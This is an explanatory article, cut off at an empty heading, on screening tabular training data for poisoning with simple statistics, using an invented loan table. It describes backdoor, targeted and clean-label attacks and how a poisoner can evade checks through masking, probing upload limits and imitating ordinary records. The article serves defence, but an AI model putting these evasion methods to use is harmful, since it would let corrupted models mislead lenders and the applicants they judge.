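# Screening tabular datasets for poisoning with simple statistics: what the checks catch and what they miss

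## Poisoned tables and what screening tries to find

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker who can write to the data adds or changes entries so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Later targets included spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, and models trained on tables of health and financial records. The document, also known as AI 100-2, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and gives them standard names.

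Much of the research concerns images. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers from 15 years of work. It deals mostly with computer vision but argues that its classification of attacks also holds for other kinds of data. In a table, each row is a record. The columns the model uses as input are its features, and the column it learns to predict is the label, which may be a class (repaid or defaulted) or a number (a price).

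### Who writes to the table

When someone applies to a lender for a loan, their answers on the form become a row in a database. The lender buys a credit score and an estimate of local house prices and adds both to the row. A year or two later, the payments system adds the outcome. An analyst then exports the rows with a known outcome, rescales the numbers, and trains a model to predict how new applications will turn out, repeating this each quarter. The analyst typed none of the values, which came from the applicants, the data vendor, the brokers who upload spreadsheets of applications, and any employee with write access to the database.

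Industrial tables instead get their records from sensors. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) note that these devices usually come from only a few suppliers, so many share the same vulnerability, and an attacker can compromise more of them with negligible extra effort. This is one way an outsider could gain control of a large share of the records.

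Few cases have been documented outside the laboratory, and none involved a table of numbers. Vassilev and colleagues list Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter, and VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service that misclassified a family of ransomware after someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of it to a virus-sharing platform. In each case, the attackers relied on the operator to keep updating the model with new submissions. A lender that retrains its model every quarter gives attackers the same opportunity, only more slowly. Operators have a good reason to retrain, because the distribution their data come from can change innocently over time, which is called drift. For example, operators of industrial plants retrain their attack detectors on recent sensor readings to keep up with drift. An attacker who imitates corrupted sensors while those readings are being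 collected can teach the detector to let the real attack through.

Some recent models, called tabular foundation models, are trained in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. At prediction time, they read a labelled table and infer a new row's label from it without further training. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, notes that data platforms let such models run directly on operational tables. An attacker then needs only write access to the source and can delete the poisoned record once the prediction has been returned. A quarterly check of an exported file would miss that record.

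### What an attacker changes, and why

An attacker can add records, alter feature values in existing records, or alter labels. Added records raise the row count and can shift the statistics of every column. Altered feature values do not change the row count and show up, if at all, only in the columns the attacker changed. Altered labels leave every feature column unchanged, so statistics computed only on the features cannot detect them.

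Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write this down as a budget. The attacker may touch at most a fixed number of records, and within those may move features up to a set distance, change labels, or, in a more general version, replace the record outright with an unrelated one. As a share of the whole table, the number of poisoned records is the poisoning fraction, written ε. If an attacker adds p records to n clean ones,

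ε = p / (n + p).

An attacker who alters or replaces records doesn't change the number of rows in the table, and ε is the number of those records divided by the number of rows.

The attacker's aim is separate from the method. An indiscriminate attack worsens a model's predictions in general. For example, if a disgruntled employee relabels several hundred randomly chosen repaid loans as defaults, the lender's model may misjudge applicants of every kind.

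A targeted attack changes the prediction for one or a few chosen cases. Someone who expects to be refused a loan next month might get a few records that closely resemble their application added to the table with the label "repaid", and other applicants would notice nothing.

A backdoor makes the model give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. Suppose a broker's poisoned records all ask for exactly 7,310 dollars and are all labeled "repaid". The model may learn to treat that amount as a sign of a good borrower, and anyone who knows the figure can ask for it. *CatBack* (2025), which describes a backdoor attack on tables, defines success as any input with the trigger receiving the attacker's label, whatever its true label. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training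 data and the later input. A loan applicant controls the later input by filling in the form.

| Kind of attack | Name and identifier in the NIST taxonomy | Predictions that change | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate attack | Availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Most of them | Falls |
| Targeted attack | Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | One or a few chosen cases | Hardly moves |
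| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Inputs that carry the trigger | Hardly moves on inputs without the trigger |
| Indiscriminate or targeted attack without control of the labels | Clean-label poisoning (NISTAML.012) | Most of them, or the chosen cases | Depends on the aim |
| Backdoor without control of the labels | Clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021) | Inputs that carry the trigger | Hardly moves on inputs without the trigger |

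"Clean-label" means that the attacker controls a record's features but not its label. This fits lending fairly well, because an applicant can type any income into the form, but the label comes from the lender's own ledger (although an applicant can earn the label "repaid" by repaying). An attack that changes only the labels is called label flipping. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses label flipping to study general loss of performance, as do many others, but Vassilev and colleagues also count it as an effective targeted attack wherever the attacker controls the labels. They add that an indiscriminate attack by label flipping may need a large percentage of the records.

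The differences in the last column of the table affect when screening is most useful. An indiscriminate attack usually shows up in the model's ordinary performance figures, though only after someone has trained the model and perhaps put it to use. Targeted attacks do not cause a significant loss of performance, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) gives this as the reason they are harder to detect. A lender who tests the model properly therefore already has some protection against indiscriminate attacks, and has most to gain from screening the data when the attack is targeted or a backdoor. It is harder to say how well simple statistics work against those attacks.

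### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and its settings, and in the strictest version the defences too. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and at most can query the trained model and see its outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, and are commonly assumed to have data from the same distribution as the training data and to know which features the model uses.

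Vassilev and colleagues judge black-box attacks to be the most practical, and *CatBack* likewise calls the black-box setting the realistic one for dataset poisoning. Defenders nonetheless tend to plan for an attacker who knows nearly everything, partly because much of that knowledge is easy to get. A lender's application form lists many of the features, and public statistics give a fair idea of how income and age are distributed. The cut-offs in common checks, such as three standard deviations from the mean, appear in textbooks, so an attacker can guess them without seeing the lender's code.

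Sosnin and colleagues prove a limit on the damage that a fully informed attacker can do with a given budget, and the limit also holds for every less informed attacker with the same budget. But a check that stops an attacker who does not know about it may fail against one who does. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an attacker between these extremes, who knows the data, the features and the model but not the defence. This attacker weighs damage to the model against the risk of detection, because a defender who discovers the poisoning may throw away the whole training set.

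Worst-case assumptions can overstate what an attacker can do. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed practitioners and found that access to training data and models is often constrained, and that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter an impractically large share of the data. This is a fair criticism of how ε, the poisoning fraction, is chosen, and a screener can address it by checking who has write access. A broker who supplies 2% of the applications and has no other access cannot poison 40% of the table. It is much harder to bound what an outsider knows, because good guesses leave no record. It seems reasonable to assume the attacker has full knowledge and to estimate the poisoning fraction from actual access.

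### Screening and sanitization

Screening means examining a dataset for signs of poisoning before a model uses it. A check can flag a value, a record, a column or the whole dataset as suspicious, and a person then decides what to do, such as calling the broker or rechecking the original documents. Data sanitization is more drastic because the defender removes the suspicious records, often without anyone reading them, and trains on the rest.

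*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows that attacks can get past defenses that remove anomalous records. The paper explains the reasoning behind removal, which is that poisoned records that look like clean ones should have little effect on the model, so an attacker has to use records that look different, and the defender can discard those. But a record can be ordinary in every respect that a check measures and still pull the model in the attacker's direction.

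Every such check needs a standard of what is normal. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes a defender who defines a region of acceptable records, called the feasible set, and trains only on the records inside it. The defender can fix this region independently of the poisoned records, for instance from legal limits or from a reference dataset believed to be clean. The defender can also compute it from the suspect table itself, which is more convenient but opens a new line of attack, because poisoned records then influence what counts as normal. Even without an attacker, outliers can distort the statistics meant to find them and so hide themselves or one another, an effect statisticians call masking.

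### Why tables suit simple statistics

A column in a table has a unit and limits, unlike a pixel in a photograph, which can take any brightness without being wrong. An applicant's age, for example, is measured in years, and a lender's applicants are at least 18. Columns are also related in known ways. A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 6% a year, repaid in equal monthly payments, costs 304.22 dollars a month, so a record with those terms and a payment of 250 dollars is either mistaken or falsified. Checking this takes one line of arithmetic and no knowledge of the model.

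Research on evasion attacks, which alter a record at prediction time and leave the training data alone, deals with the same constraints. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites evasion methods that account for variables a fraudster cannot edit, dependencies between features, and the integrity constraints of a database. Rules can easily find a poisoner who ignores such constraints, but one who respects them has fewer ways to alter the data, though possibly still enough for the attack to work.

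### The loan table

All the worked numbers come from one invented table of 10,000 loan applications. It has 100 numeric feature columns, such as income, age and loan amount, and a label that records whether the borrower repaid. The table contains 100 poisoned records, so the poisoned fraction ε is 0.01.

Each feature column is rescaled to a common scale by subtracting the column mean from every value and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, so that the clean records have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every column. A rescaled value is called a z-score and gives the distance from the column mean in standard deviations. If the mean income is 60,000 dollars and the standard deviation is 25,000, an applicant with an income of 110,000 dollars has a z-score of 2.

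This invented table is rescaled using the mean and standard deviation of the clean records. A real lender cannot tell which records are clean, so it would have to take both numbers from an earlier table that it trusts. If it rescaled a suspect table by that table's own mean and standard deviation, every column would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whatever the attacker wrote, and neither number could reveal the poisoning. Rescaling also removes the units, so checks on age limits and monthly payment arithmetic need the original values.

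A check on this table can raise a false alarm by flagging clean data, or it can miss poisoned data. A very good check might flag 80% of poisoned records and only 1% of clean ones. It would then flag 80 of the 100 poisoned records and miss 20. It would also flag 99 of the 9,900 clean records, so more than half of its 179 flags would be false alarms. If only 10 of the 10,000 records were poisoned, the same check would flag 8 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, so roughly one flag in thirteen would be correct.

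A stricter check misses fewer poisoned records but flags more genuine ones. These false alarms fall mostly on unusual applicants, such as the very rich, the very old, and self-employed people who had a strange year. If the lender deletes their records, its model learns less about people like them. A poisoned record that the check misses has no visible effect until the attacker exploits it.

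## Mean, standard deviation and extreme values, column by column

Screening usually begins by checking each column separately, because that takes one pass through the file and needs no model. A laptop can check 10,000 loan applications in about a second. Many organisations already run such checks to catch ordinary errors. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* describes a system at Google that hundreds of product teams use to look for anomalies in several petabytes of production data a day.

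### The column profile

A column's profile lists the number of values, the share missing, the mean, the standard deviation, the minimum and maximum, a few quantiles, and the number of distinct values. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the column lies, so the 50% quantile is the median, and one value in a hundred lies above the 99% quantile. The label column needs a profile too, because relabelling 100 repaid loans as defaults would change only that column, raising the default rate by one percentage point.

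Different manipulations move different figures. Here is one rescaled column of the loan table, assuming that the clean values follow the normal distribution (the bell curve):

| What the attacker writes | Mean | Standard deviation | Maximum | What else moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 1.00 | about 3.9 | |
| 5 in 100 records | 0.05 | 1.11 | 5 | 99% quantile, from 2.3 to 3.9 or so |
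| 2 in 100 records | 0.02 | 1.01 | about 3.9 | One value occurs 100 times |
| 0 in 100 records | 0.00 | 0.99 | about 3.9 | One value occurs 100 times |
| Blanks in 100 records | 0.00 | 1.00 | about 3.9 | Missing share, from 0% to 1% |
| 50 in a single record | 0.005 | 1.12 | 50 | |

One absurd value raises the standard deviation slightly more than 100 values of 2 do, but checking the column's maximum reveals it immediately. Those 100 values are much harder to detect. The mean of 10,000 clean values typically varies by about 0.01 between samples, so a shift of 0.02 could easily be chance. Even a shift of 0.05 is informative only if the screener knows from trusted data what the mean should be.

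Keeping raw counts as well as percentages helps, because rounding to whole percentages can hide almost 100 newly blanked records in a table of 10,000 rows. *A Survey of Data Quality Measurement and Monitoring Tools* (2019) compared the share of missing values that different tools reported for the same column of fax numbers. One tool gave 55%, two gave 55.2%, and the rest gave 55.17%. Sampling can also hide changes, since a 10% sample misses a single extreme record nine times out of ten. *A Survey on Sampling and Profiling over Big Data (Technical Report)* (2020) notes that one pass gives exact counts of rows and missing values, but that counting distinct values in very large tables strains memory, which is a reason to estimate from a sample.

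For date columns, it is useful to plot the number of records over time. *Dead or Alive* (2023), which describes a profiling tool for data scientists, shows a table whose records span 17 years, with large spikes in some periods, such as early 2012. A batch of added records could cause such a spike, but so could a busy month or the merger of two databases.

### Z-scores and their false alarms

The minimum and maximum show only the two most extreme values in a column. A common way to list every suspicious value is to flag any with a z-score above 3 or below −3. In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie that far out, so the rule would flag about 2,700 of the loan table's one million feature values even if all of them were clean.

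If the columns are independent, a clean record has a 1 − 0.9973^100, or about 24%, chance of containing at least one flagged value. Suppose each of the 100 poisoned records has a value of 5 in some column. The rule flags all of them, along with about 2,350 clean records, so only 4% of the flagged records are poisoned. A lender who deleted every flagged record would lose nearly a quarter of the table.

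Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, explain why a limit that seems strict for one value is often exceeded in a large sample. A single value from a normal distribution has a probability of 0.00135 of being 3 or more standard deviations above the mean. The largest of 40 values reaches 3 about 5% of the time, the largest of 100 about 13% of the time, and the largest of 10,000 almost always. Raising the limit to 4 cuts the expected false alarms in the loan table from 2,700 to about 63. A limit of 5 leaves fewer than one, but it also lets a poisoned value of 4.5 pass.

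False alarms matter more when a flag feeds into an automatic verdict. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents audited the provenance of datasets by scoring five sub-tasks and then judging the overall risk. The score for statistical anomalies was the second strongest predictor of a "high risk" verdict (odds ratio about 145), after the score for consistency with other datasets (about 648). These ratios measure how closely the agents' verdicts followed their own scores, so the verdicts could still be wrong.

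### Masking

The z-scores so far used the mean and standard deviation of the clean records. A screener who has only the suspect table must compute both from that table, including its outliers, which limits how large any z-score can be.

Take n − 1 values of 0 and one value of ny, where y is any positive number. The mean is y and the standard deviation is y√n, so the z-score of the outlier is

(ny − y) / (y√n) = (n − 1) / √n.

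Suppose all but one of the n values in a column are equal. Moving the outlier further away increases the standard deviation in the same proportion as the outlier's distance from the mean, so its z-score stays at (n − 1)/√n. Iglewicz and Hoaglin cite a 1988 proof that no z-score in any sample of n values can exceed this figure. The maximum is 1.79 for 5 values, 2.85 for 10, 3.02 for 11 and 4.25 for 20, so a limit of 3 can never flag anything in a column of 10 values.

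Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, came across the upper limit on z-scores by accident. They had usage figures for 600,000 disk drives in groups of 14 and wanted to find drives that were performing badly compared with the rest of their group. The z-scores stopped abruptly at 3.474. The team that supplied the data attributed this to physical limits of the drives, but 3.474 is 13/√14, the largest z-score possible in a group of 14.

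For a column of 10,000 values the ceiling is about 100, so a lone outlier has nowhere to hide. A group of outliers does. Suppose a fraction ε of the column sits at one value D, and the rest has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The column mean is then εD and the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is (1 − ε)(1 + εD²). The z-score of the group is

D√(1 − ε) / √(1 + εD²),

and as D grows this approaches √((1 − ε)/ε). At 1% the limit is 9.9, at 3% it is 5.7, at 10% it is 3.0 and at 20% it is 2.0. An attacker who controls a tenth of the records and writes the same enormous income in each of them would therefore stay within a z-score limit of 3.

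Chamness and Traylor prove the equivalent formula for k outliers among n values, √((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk)). This limit is exact when the outliers are equal, but unequal outliers can slightly exceed it. They also use the formula to find how large a sample must be before z-scores are worth computing. They give a minimum of 55 values for five outliers to reach a z-score of 4, but their formula yields 86.

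Masking hides the records from the z-score rule, but it clearly changes the column's profile. If 10% of incomes are 10 standard deviations above the clean mean, the column's standard deviation roughly triples, from 25,000 dollars to about 79,000. Anyone who compared this with last quarter's profile would notice the change.

### The median and the median absolute deviation

The usual remedy is to replace both the mean and the standard deviation with statistics that a few extreme values cannot move far. The median replaces the mean. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, replaces the standard deviation: subtract the median from every value, drop the minus signs, and take the median of the results. Iglewicz and Hoaglin combine the two in a modified z-score,

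M = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD,

and suggest flagging values where M is above 3.5 or below −3.5. The constant is there because in normal data the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so M and the ordinary z-score then agree.

Their worked example is a column of ten numbers, sorted here by size: 2.1, 2.1, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.6, 8.2 and 8.3. The last two are plainly out of place. The mean is 3.54, the standard deviation is 2.49, and the median is 2.45, halfway between the fifth and sixth numbers. The sorted distances from the median are 0.05, 0.05, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, 5.75 and 5.85, so the MAD, which is the median of these distances, is 0.15.

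| Value | Z-score | Modified z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (twice) | −0.58 | −1.57 |
| 2.3 (twice) | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 2.4 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 2.5 | −0.42 | 0.22 |
| 2.6 (twice) | −0.38 | 0.67 |
| 8.2 | 1.87 | 25.86 |
| 8.3 | 1.91 | 26.31 |

The ordinary rule flags nothing, and the modified one flags both outliers by a wide margin. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which someone types 63.1 instead of 6.31 in a column of five lengths. The mistyped value has a z-score of 1.79 and a median-based score of 1,277.5.

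Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the values that someone must replace to push a statistic arbitrarily far. One value is enough for the mean and the standard deviation, so their breakdown point in a large column is effectively 0%. The median and the MAD have a breakdown point of about 50%, the highest possible, because beyond that the outliers are the majority and become the norm. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, breaks down at 25%.

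A statistic can still shift before it breaks down. If an attacker moves part of the rescaled column to 10 standard deviations above the clean mean, the two scores for those values compare as follows:

| Share of the column moved | Limit of the z-score at any distance | Z-score | Modified z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 3% | 5.7 | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

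On clean data, the MAD varies more from sample to sample than the standard deviation does. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) gives its efficiency on normally distributed data as about 0.37, so it needs about 2.7 times as many values for the same precision. This is a drawback with 20 records but hardly matters with 10,000.

The constant that scales the MAD causes trouble more often. Rousseeuw and Hubert include a factor of 1.4826 (1/0.6745) in their definition of the MAD and flag scores above 2.5. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) also includes the factor but uses a cut-off of 3.5, and *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses 3. Anyone judging a colleague's screening needs to know whether the code includes the constant. A cut-off of 3.5 flags about 465 of a million clean normal values with the constant and about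 18,000 without it, because 3.5 unscaled MADs are only 2.36 standard deviations.

The median-based rule fails when more than half the values in a column are equal. Suppose the lender records how many payments each applicant missed in the past two years, and 70% missed none. The median is 0 and most distances from it are 0, so the MAD is also 0. Dividing by it gives an infinite score to everyone who missed a payment. Depending on how the programmer handled division by zero, the code flags all 3,000 of these applicants, stops with an error, or silently skips the column. The silent skip is the worst outcome because the screening report then shows no flags for that column. It is better to check the share of zeros separately and apply the rule only to the nonzero values.

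### Skewed columns

Incomes have a long upper tail, and neither rule works well on such data. Suppose the lender's incomes have a mean of 60,000 dollars and a standard deviation of 25,000, and that their logarithms are normally distributed, a reasonable first approximation. The z-score limits are then 135,000 dollars at the top and −15,000 at the bottom. About 130 of 10,000 honest applicants earn more than the upper limit, roughly ten times as many as in a normal column. No income falls below the lower limit, so the rule would not flag an attacker's entry of 1 dollar.

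Switching to the median doesn't help here. The upper limit becomes about 131,000 dollars, and the rule flags about 150 honest applicants, slightly more than before. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) tested such rules on battery data and warns that the usual constant can mislead when a column is asymmetric or otherwise non-normal.

Taking logarithms first solves most of the problem. In this example, the limits three standard deviations from the mean logarithm correspond to incomes of about 16,700 and 184,000 dollars. They flag about 27 clean records, split evenly between the two ends. Zero and negative incomes, such as that of a self-employed applicant who made a loss, have no logarithm, so those records need a separate check.

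Where logarithms don't suit a column, quantiles can set the limits. The boxplot rule, the best-known version, flags values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the 25% quantile or above the 75% quantile. Iglewicz and Hoaglin treat it as a way to find values worth checking. In simulations, it flagged at least one value in 52% of clean normal samples of 100, compared with 0.3% when the multiple was 3 instead of 1.5. Both versions assume the column is symmetric. Rousseeuw and Hubert warn that the usual boxplot typically flags many regular values in skewed columns, and point to a version that adjusts for skewness.

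A cruder option is to flag the lowest and highest 0.1% of each column. This flags 20 values per column, or 2,000 in the whole loan table, even if the data is clean. Monitoring the quantiles themselves is more useful. *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), a survey of data-quality tools, describes checks that compare a quantile, such as the 95% quantile, with an expected value and raise an alert if the difference is too large.

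Some screeners cap the number of flags instead. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) flags training records whose anomaly score is more than 4 MADs above the median of their group, but never more than 10% of a group, so that groups with long tails do not dominate. The cap makes sense for honest errors but is riskier against an attacker, because a group in which 15% of the records are poisoned would keep at least a third of them.

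### Category columns

A column such as the purpose of the loan or the applicant's state has no mean, so its profile is a frequency table, which lists every distinct value with its count. The tool in *Dead or Alive* shows up to ten of the most frequent values in such a column. In one example, these values reveal that some records give their county as "---".

A list of the most frequent values omits the rare ones, which are often more interesting. Automated profilers may omit them too. The profiler in *ProfiliTable* (2026), which uses a language model to write the profiling code, has instructions to list all values if there are fewer than about 20 and otherwise to sample five to ten. A screener should also sort the values from least to most frequent and read those that occur in, for example, fewer than 10 of the 10,000 records. Most will be misspellings. In a column like employer's name, nearly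 every value is rare, so rarity means very little.

Poisoned records that share a category make that category more common. If 5 applicants normally want a loan for a boat and 100 poisoned records give the same purpose, boats account for about 1% of the table. That share looks unremarkable to anyone who doesn't know the earlier count.

Frequency tables also work on numbers. The backdoor triggered by a loan amount of exactly 7,310 dollars would pass every rule so far, since 7,310 is an ordinary amount. But if 100 applicants asked for that amount, it would appear near the top of the frequency table, among round figures like 5,000 and 10,000.

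### Different tables with the same figures

In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four small datasets, now known as Anscombe's quartet, to persuade his colleagues to plot their data. Each has 11 pairs of x and y values. In all four, x has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 3.32, y has a mean of 7.50 and a standard deviation of 2.03, the correlation is 0.82, and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. On a plot, the points in the first are scattered loosely around a line, and those in the second form a smooth curve. In the third, all the points but one lie on a straight line, and in the fourth, x is 8 in every pair but one.

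The third and fourth datasets each contain an outlier. In the third, the outlying y value of 12.74 passes the ordinary rule with a z-score of 2.58, but its modified z-score of 3.69 flags it. In the fourth, the outlying x value of 19 has a z-score of 3.02, the highest possible with 11 values, so the ordinary rule only just catches it. Ten of the eleven values in that column are equal, so its MAD is 0 and the modified z-score is undefined.

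A fuller profile would tell the four apart if it included their medians and maxima, which differ. Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, started from the Datasaurus, a set of points that Alberto Cairo drew in the shape of a dinosaur. Their program produced twelve more datasets, including a star, a circle and a set of parallel lines, whose means, standard deviations and correlation all match the dinosaur's to two decimal places. Making a comparable set took about ten minutes on a laptop. They then did the same with the median, the interquartile range and a rank correlation. They also made six single columns with identical boxplots, although the values bunch to one side in some and at both ends in others.

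These examples rearrange an entire dataset, and an attacker who controls 1% of the records can do far less. They still show that a matching profile doesn't prove two tables are alike. A histogram, which counts the values in each of many narrow intervals, would immediately distinguish the six columns, and a screener can look through 100 histograms in a few minutes. But the dinosaur appears only when x and y are plotted together, and 100 columns make 4,950 pairs to plot.

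## Rules for valid values and consistent records

A column profile describes the values a table contains, whereas a validity rule is the screener's advance decision about which values are allowed. A rule that every borrower must be at least 18 flags an age of 16 even if a thousand other records share it, so masking has no effect on the rule.

### Where a limit comes from

A limit can rest on what is possible, on what someone who knows the subject finds plausible, or on what earlier data contained.

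The limits on which values are possible come from logic, arithmetic, law and the lender's own terms. An age cannot be negative, and a lender that refuses minors has no borrowers aged 17. A value outside these limits is wrong, so false alarms are rare. But the limits are wide enough to allow an income of 40 million dollars.

A loan officer can set narrower limits from experience, without looking at the suspect table, but some genuine records will fall outside them. In its guidelines on checking survey data, Statistics Canada warns against rules that introduce bias by imposing an implicit model. Deleting every 23-year-old with a high income because someone thought such people unlikely would introduce this kind of bias.

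A program can compute limits for all 100 columns from earlier data in seconds, without an expert. These limits become outdated as wages rise, and an attacker who could write to the earlier table may already have widened them.

Statisticians call such rules edits. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) distinguishes hard edits, which identify errors, from soft edits, which mark values that deserve investigation. Rules that exclude impossible values make good hard edits, while the other two kinds of rule are safer as soft edits.

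### Limits learned from the suspect table

When no earlier table exists, learning the limits from the table under examination does not help, because every value in a column lies between that column's minimum and maximum. If the attacker wrote an income of 2 million dollars, the learned maximum is at least 2 million, so the rule does not flag it. A learned list of categories likewise includes any category the attacker invented.

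Learning rules from a sample helps very little. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes Deequ, an Amazon library that can suggest rules from observed values. It proposes a range for a numeric column and a list of permitted values for a column with few distinct values. The team tested this on about 5,000 Twitter users, learning rules from a tenth of the records and checking them on the rest. The learned list of ten languages covered 99.1% of the remaining records but omitted rare languages such as Turkish and Hungarian.

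In the loan table, a 10% sample would contain about 10 of the 100 poisoned records, and the chance that it contains none is roughly 1 in 40,000. Even in a clean column, about 9 of the 9,000 unsampled values exceed the largest of the 1,000 sampled. A rule learned from the sample could therefore accept the attacker's values while flagging genuine ones.

Schelter and colleagues rely on a person to select and validate the suggestions. This review protects against poisoning only if the person compares the suggestions with something outside the table, such as the lender's terms.

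### From single values to whole records

The screening should check data types first, because later comparisons can go wrong without an error message. For example, "9000" is larger than "300000" when the two are compared as text. In most programming languages, NaN ("not a number") is neither above nor below any limit, so code that flags incomes below 5,000 or above 300,000 dollars misses it. Flagging every income that is not between those limits catches it.

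Units are harder to check because a monthly income of 5,000 dollars is a valid value in a column of annual incomes. Comparing medians by source helps, because if one broker's spreadsheets use monthly figures, the median income of that broker's applicants will be about a twelfth of everyone else's.

Range rules follow. Each limit needs a written reason, so that anyone who later wants to widen it knows what they are overruling.

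For a category column, the rule is a list of permitted values. The screener should standardise spelling before applying the list. After the language rule failed in the Twitter test, Schelter and colleagues found both "en-gb" and "en-GB" in the column.

Rules for missing values should state when a blank is acceptable. For example, a co-applicant's income should be blank if there is no co-applicant and filled in if there is one. The check also has to recognise placeholders such as −1 or 999, which some systems write instead of a blank, so that it doesn't treat them as real values.

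Cross-field rules compare values within a record. For example, years in employment can't exceed age, and salary plus other income must equal total income. An attacker who changes one of these values has to change the others to match.

US mortgage lenders must check their annual register of loans and applications against official rules of this kind before filing it with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB's *2021 Edit Specifications* divide these rules, called edits, into syntactical, validity and quality edits. A telephone number in the wrong format breaks a validity edit, and the lender cannot submit the register until it corrects all syntactical and validity errors. The CFPB still lists required edits in its 2026 filing instructions.

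Quality edits check whether values are plausible. One of them, which the software vendor ICE Mortgage Technology reproduces in its *Fixed Issues*, covers discount points, the fee a borrower pays up front for a lower interest rate. It flags a record for the lender to review if the fee exceeds 15% of the loan, or if it equals or exceeds the total loan costs, which include the fee.

Published rules help honest lenders prepare their files, but they also show an attacker what will pass. People can also work out secret rules from which uploads fail. For example, a broker whose upload fails with an income of 310,000 dollars and succeeds with 290,000 knows roughly where the limit is.

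### Keys and duplicates

Each application number should occur only once in the table and should also appear in the lender's other records, such as the payments ledger. An employee who adds a fake loan to the training table then has to add it to the ledger as well, which may require a different password.

When every record has a unique application number, no two full rows are identical, even if one was copied from the other. The search for exact duplicates must therefore leave out the application number, the submission time and any other value that the system assigns automatically. The screener groups the records by their remaining values and lists every group with more than one member. Records with identical features but different labels should go in a separate list, since one of the labels may be false.

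The columns determine how surprising a duplicate is. Many honest applicants share an age, a rounded income and a loan amount, but two records that match in all 100 columns of the loan table almost certainly come from the same application, either entered twice or copied.

Near duplicates take more work. For 10,000 records there are 49,995,000 pairs, which a laptop can compare in a minute or so. There are two useful measures of closeness:

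- **Distance:** subtract one rescaled record from the other, square the 100 differences, add them up and take the square root. If the columns are independent and normally distributed, two clean records are typically about 14 apart, and the closest pair in the whole table is about 9 apart. A copy with one value changed by 2 standard deviations is only 2 away from its original.
- **Number of equal values:** count the columns in which the two records agree exactly. This works better when someone has changed one value a lot. Raising an income from 60,000 to 250,000 dollars moves the copy 7.6 away from the original, but the two still agree in 99 columns.

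Real columns are correlated, so genuine records lie closer together than in this example. The screener should therefore set the cut-off using pairs from a trusted table. With millions of records, comparing every pair takes too long. A common shortcut is to round the values and compare only records whose rounded values match in a few columns. This can miss close pairs, such as incomes of 59,499 and 59,501 dollars, which round to different thousands. Repeating the search with shifted boundaries helps catch them.

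### Eight rules and three records

Here are eight rules for the loan table, applied to three records. Each applicant asks to borrow $10,000 over 36 months at 6% a year.

| Rule | Basis of the limit | Impossible record | Implausible record | Poisoned record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income is a number of dollars a year, never blank | Possible | 65,000 | 340,000 | 60,000 |
| Total income is between 5,000 and 300,000 | Observed | 65,000 | 340,000 (flag) | 60,000 |
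| Age is at least 18 | Possible | 34 | 23 | 41 |
| Purpose is on the lender's list of 12 | Possible | Car | Boat | Car |
| Years in employment are at most age minus 14 | Plausible | 41 (flag) | 2 | 12 |
| Salary plus other income equals total income | Possible | 52,000 + 3,000 (flag) | 340,000 + 0 | 58,000 + 2,000 |
| Monthly payment follows from amount, rate and term | Possible | 250.00 (flag) | 304.22 | 304.22 |
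| Application number occurs once | Possible | Once | Once | Once |

The impossible record breaks three rules, although each of its values would pass a range check. The employment rule is soft, because a few people did start work at 13 on a family farm, but nobody aged 34 has worked for 41 years.

The implausible record might be correct and belong to a professional footballer, or it might contain an error by someone who earns 34,000 dollars and typed an extra zero. Calling the person would show which is true.

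An employee with write access made up the last record and labeled it "repaid". It passes all eight rules, either because the employee knew them or because they imitated ordinary applicants' records. Checking the application number against the payments ledger could catch it, but no rule that uses only this table would.

### Validation software

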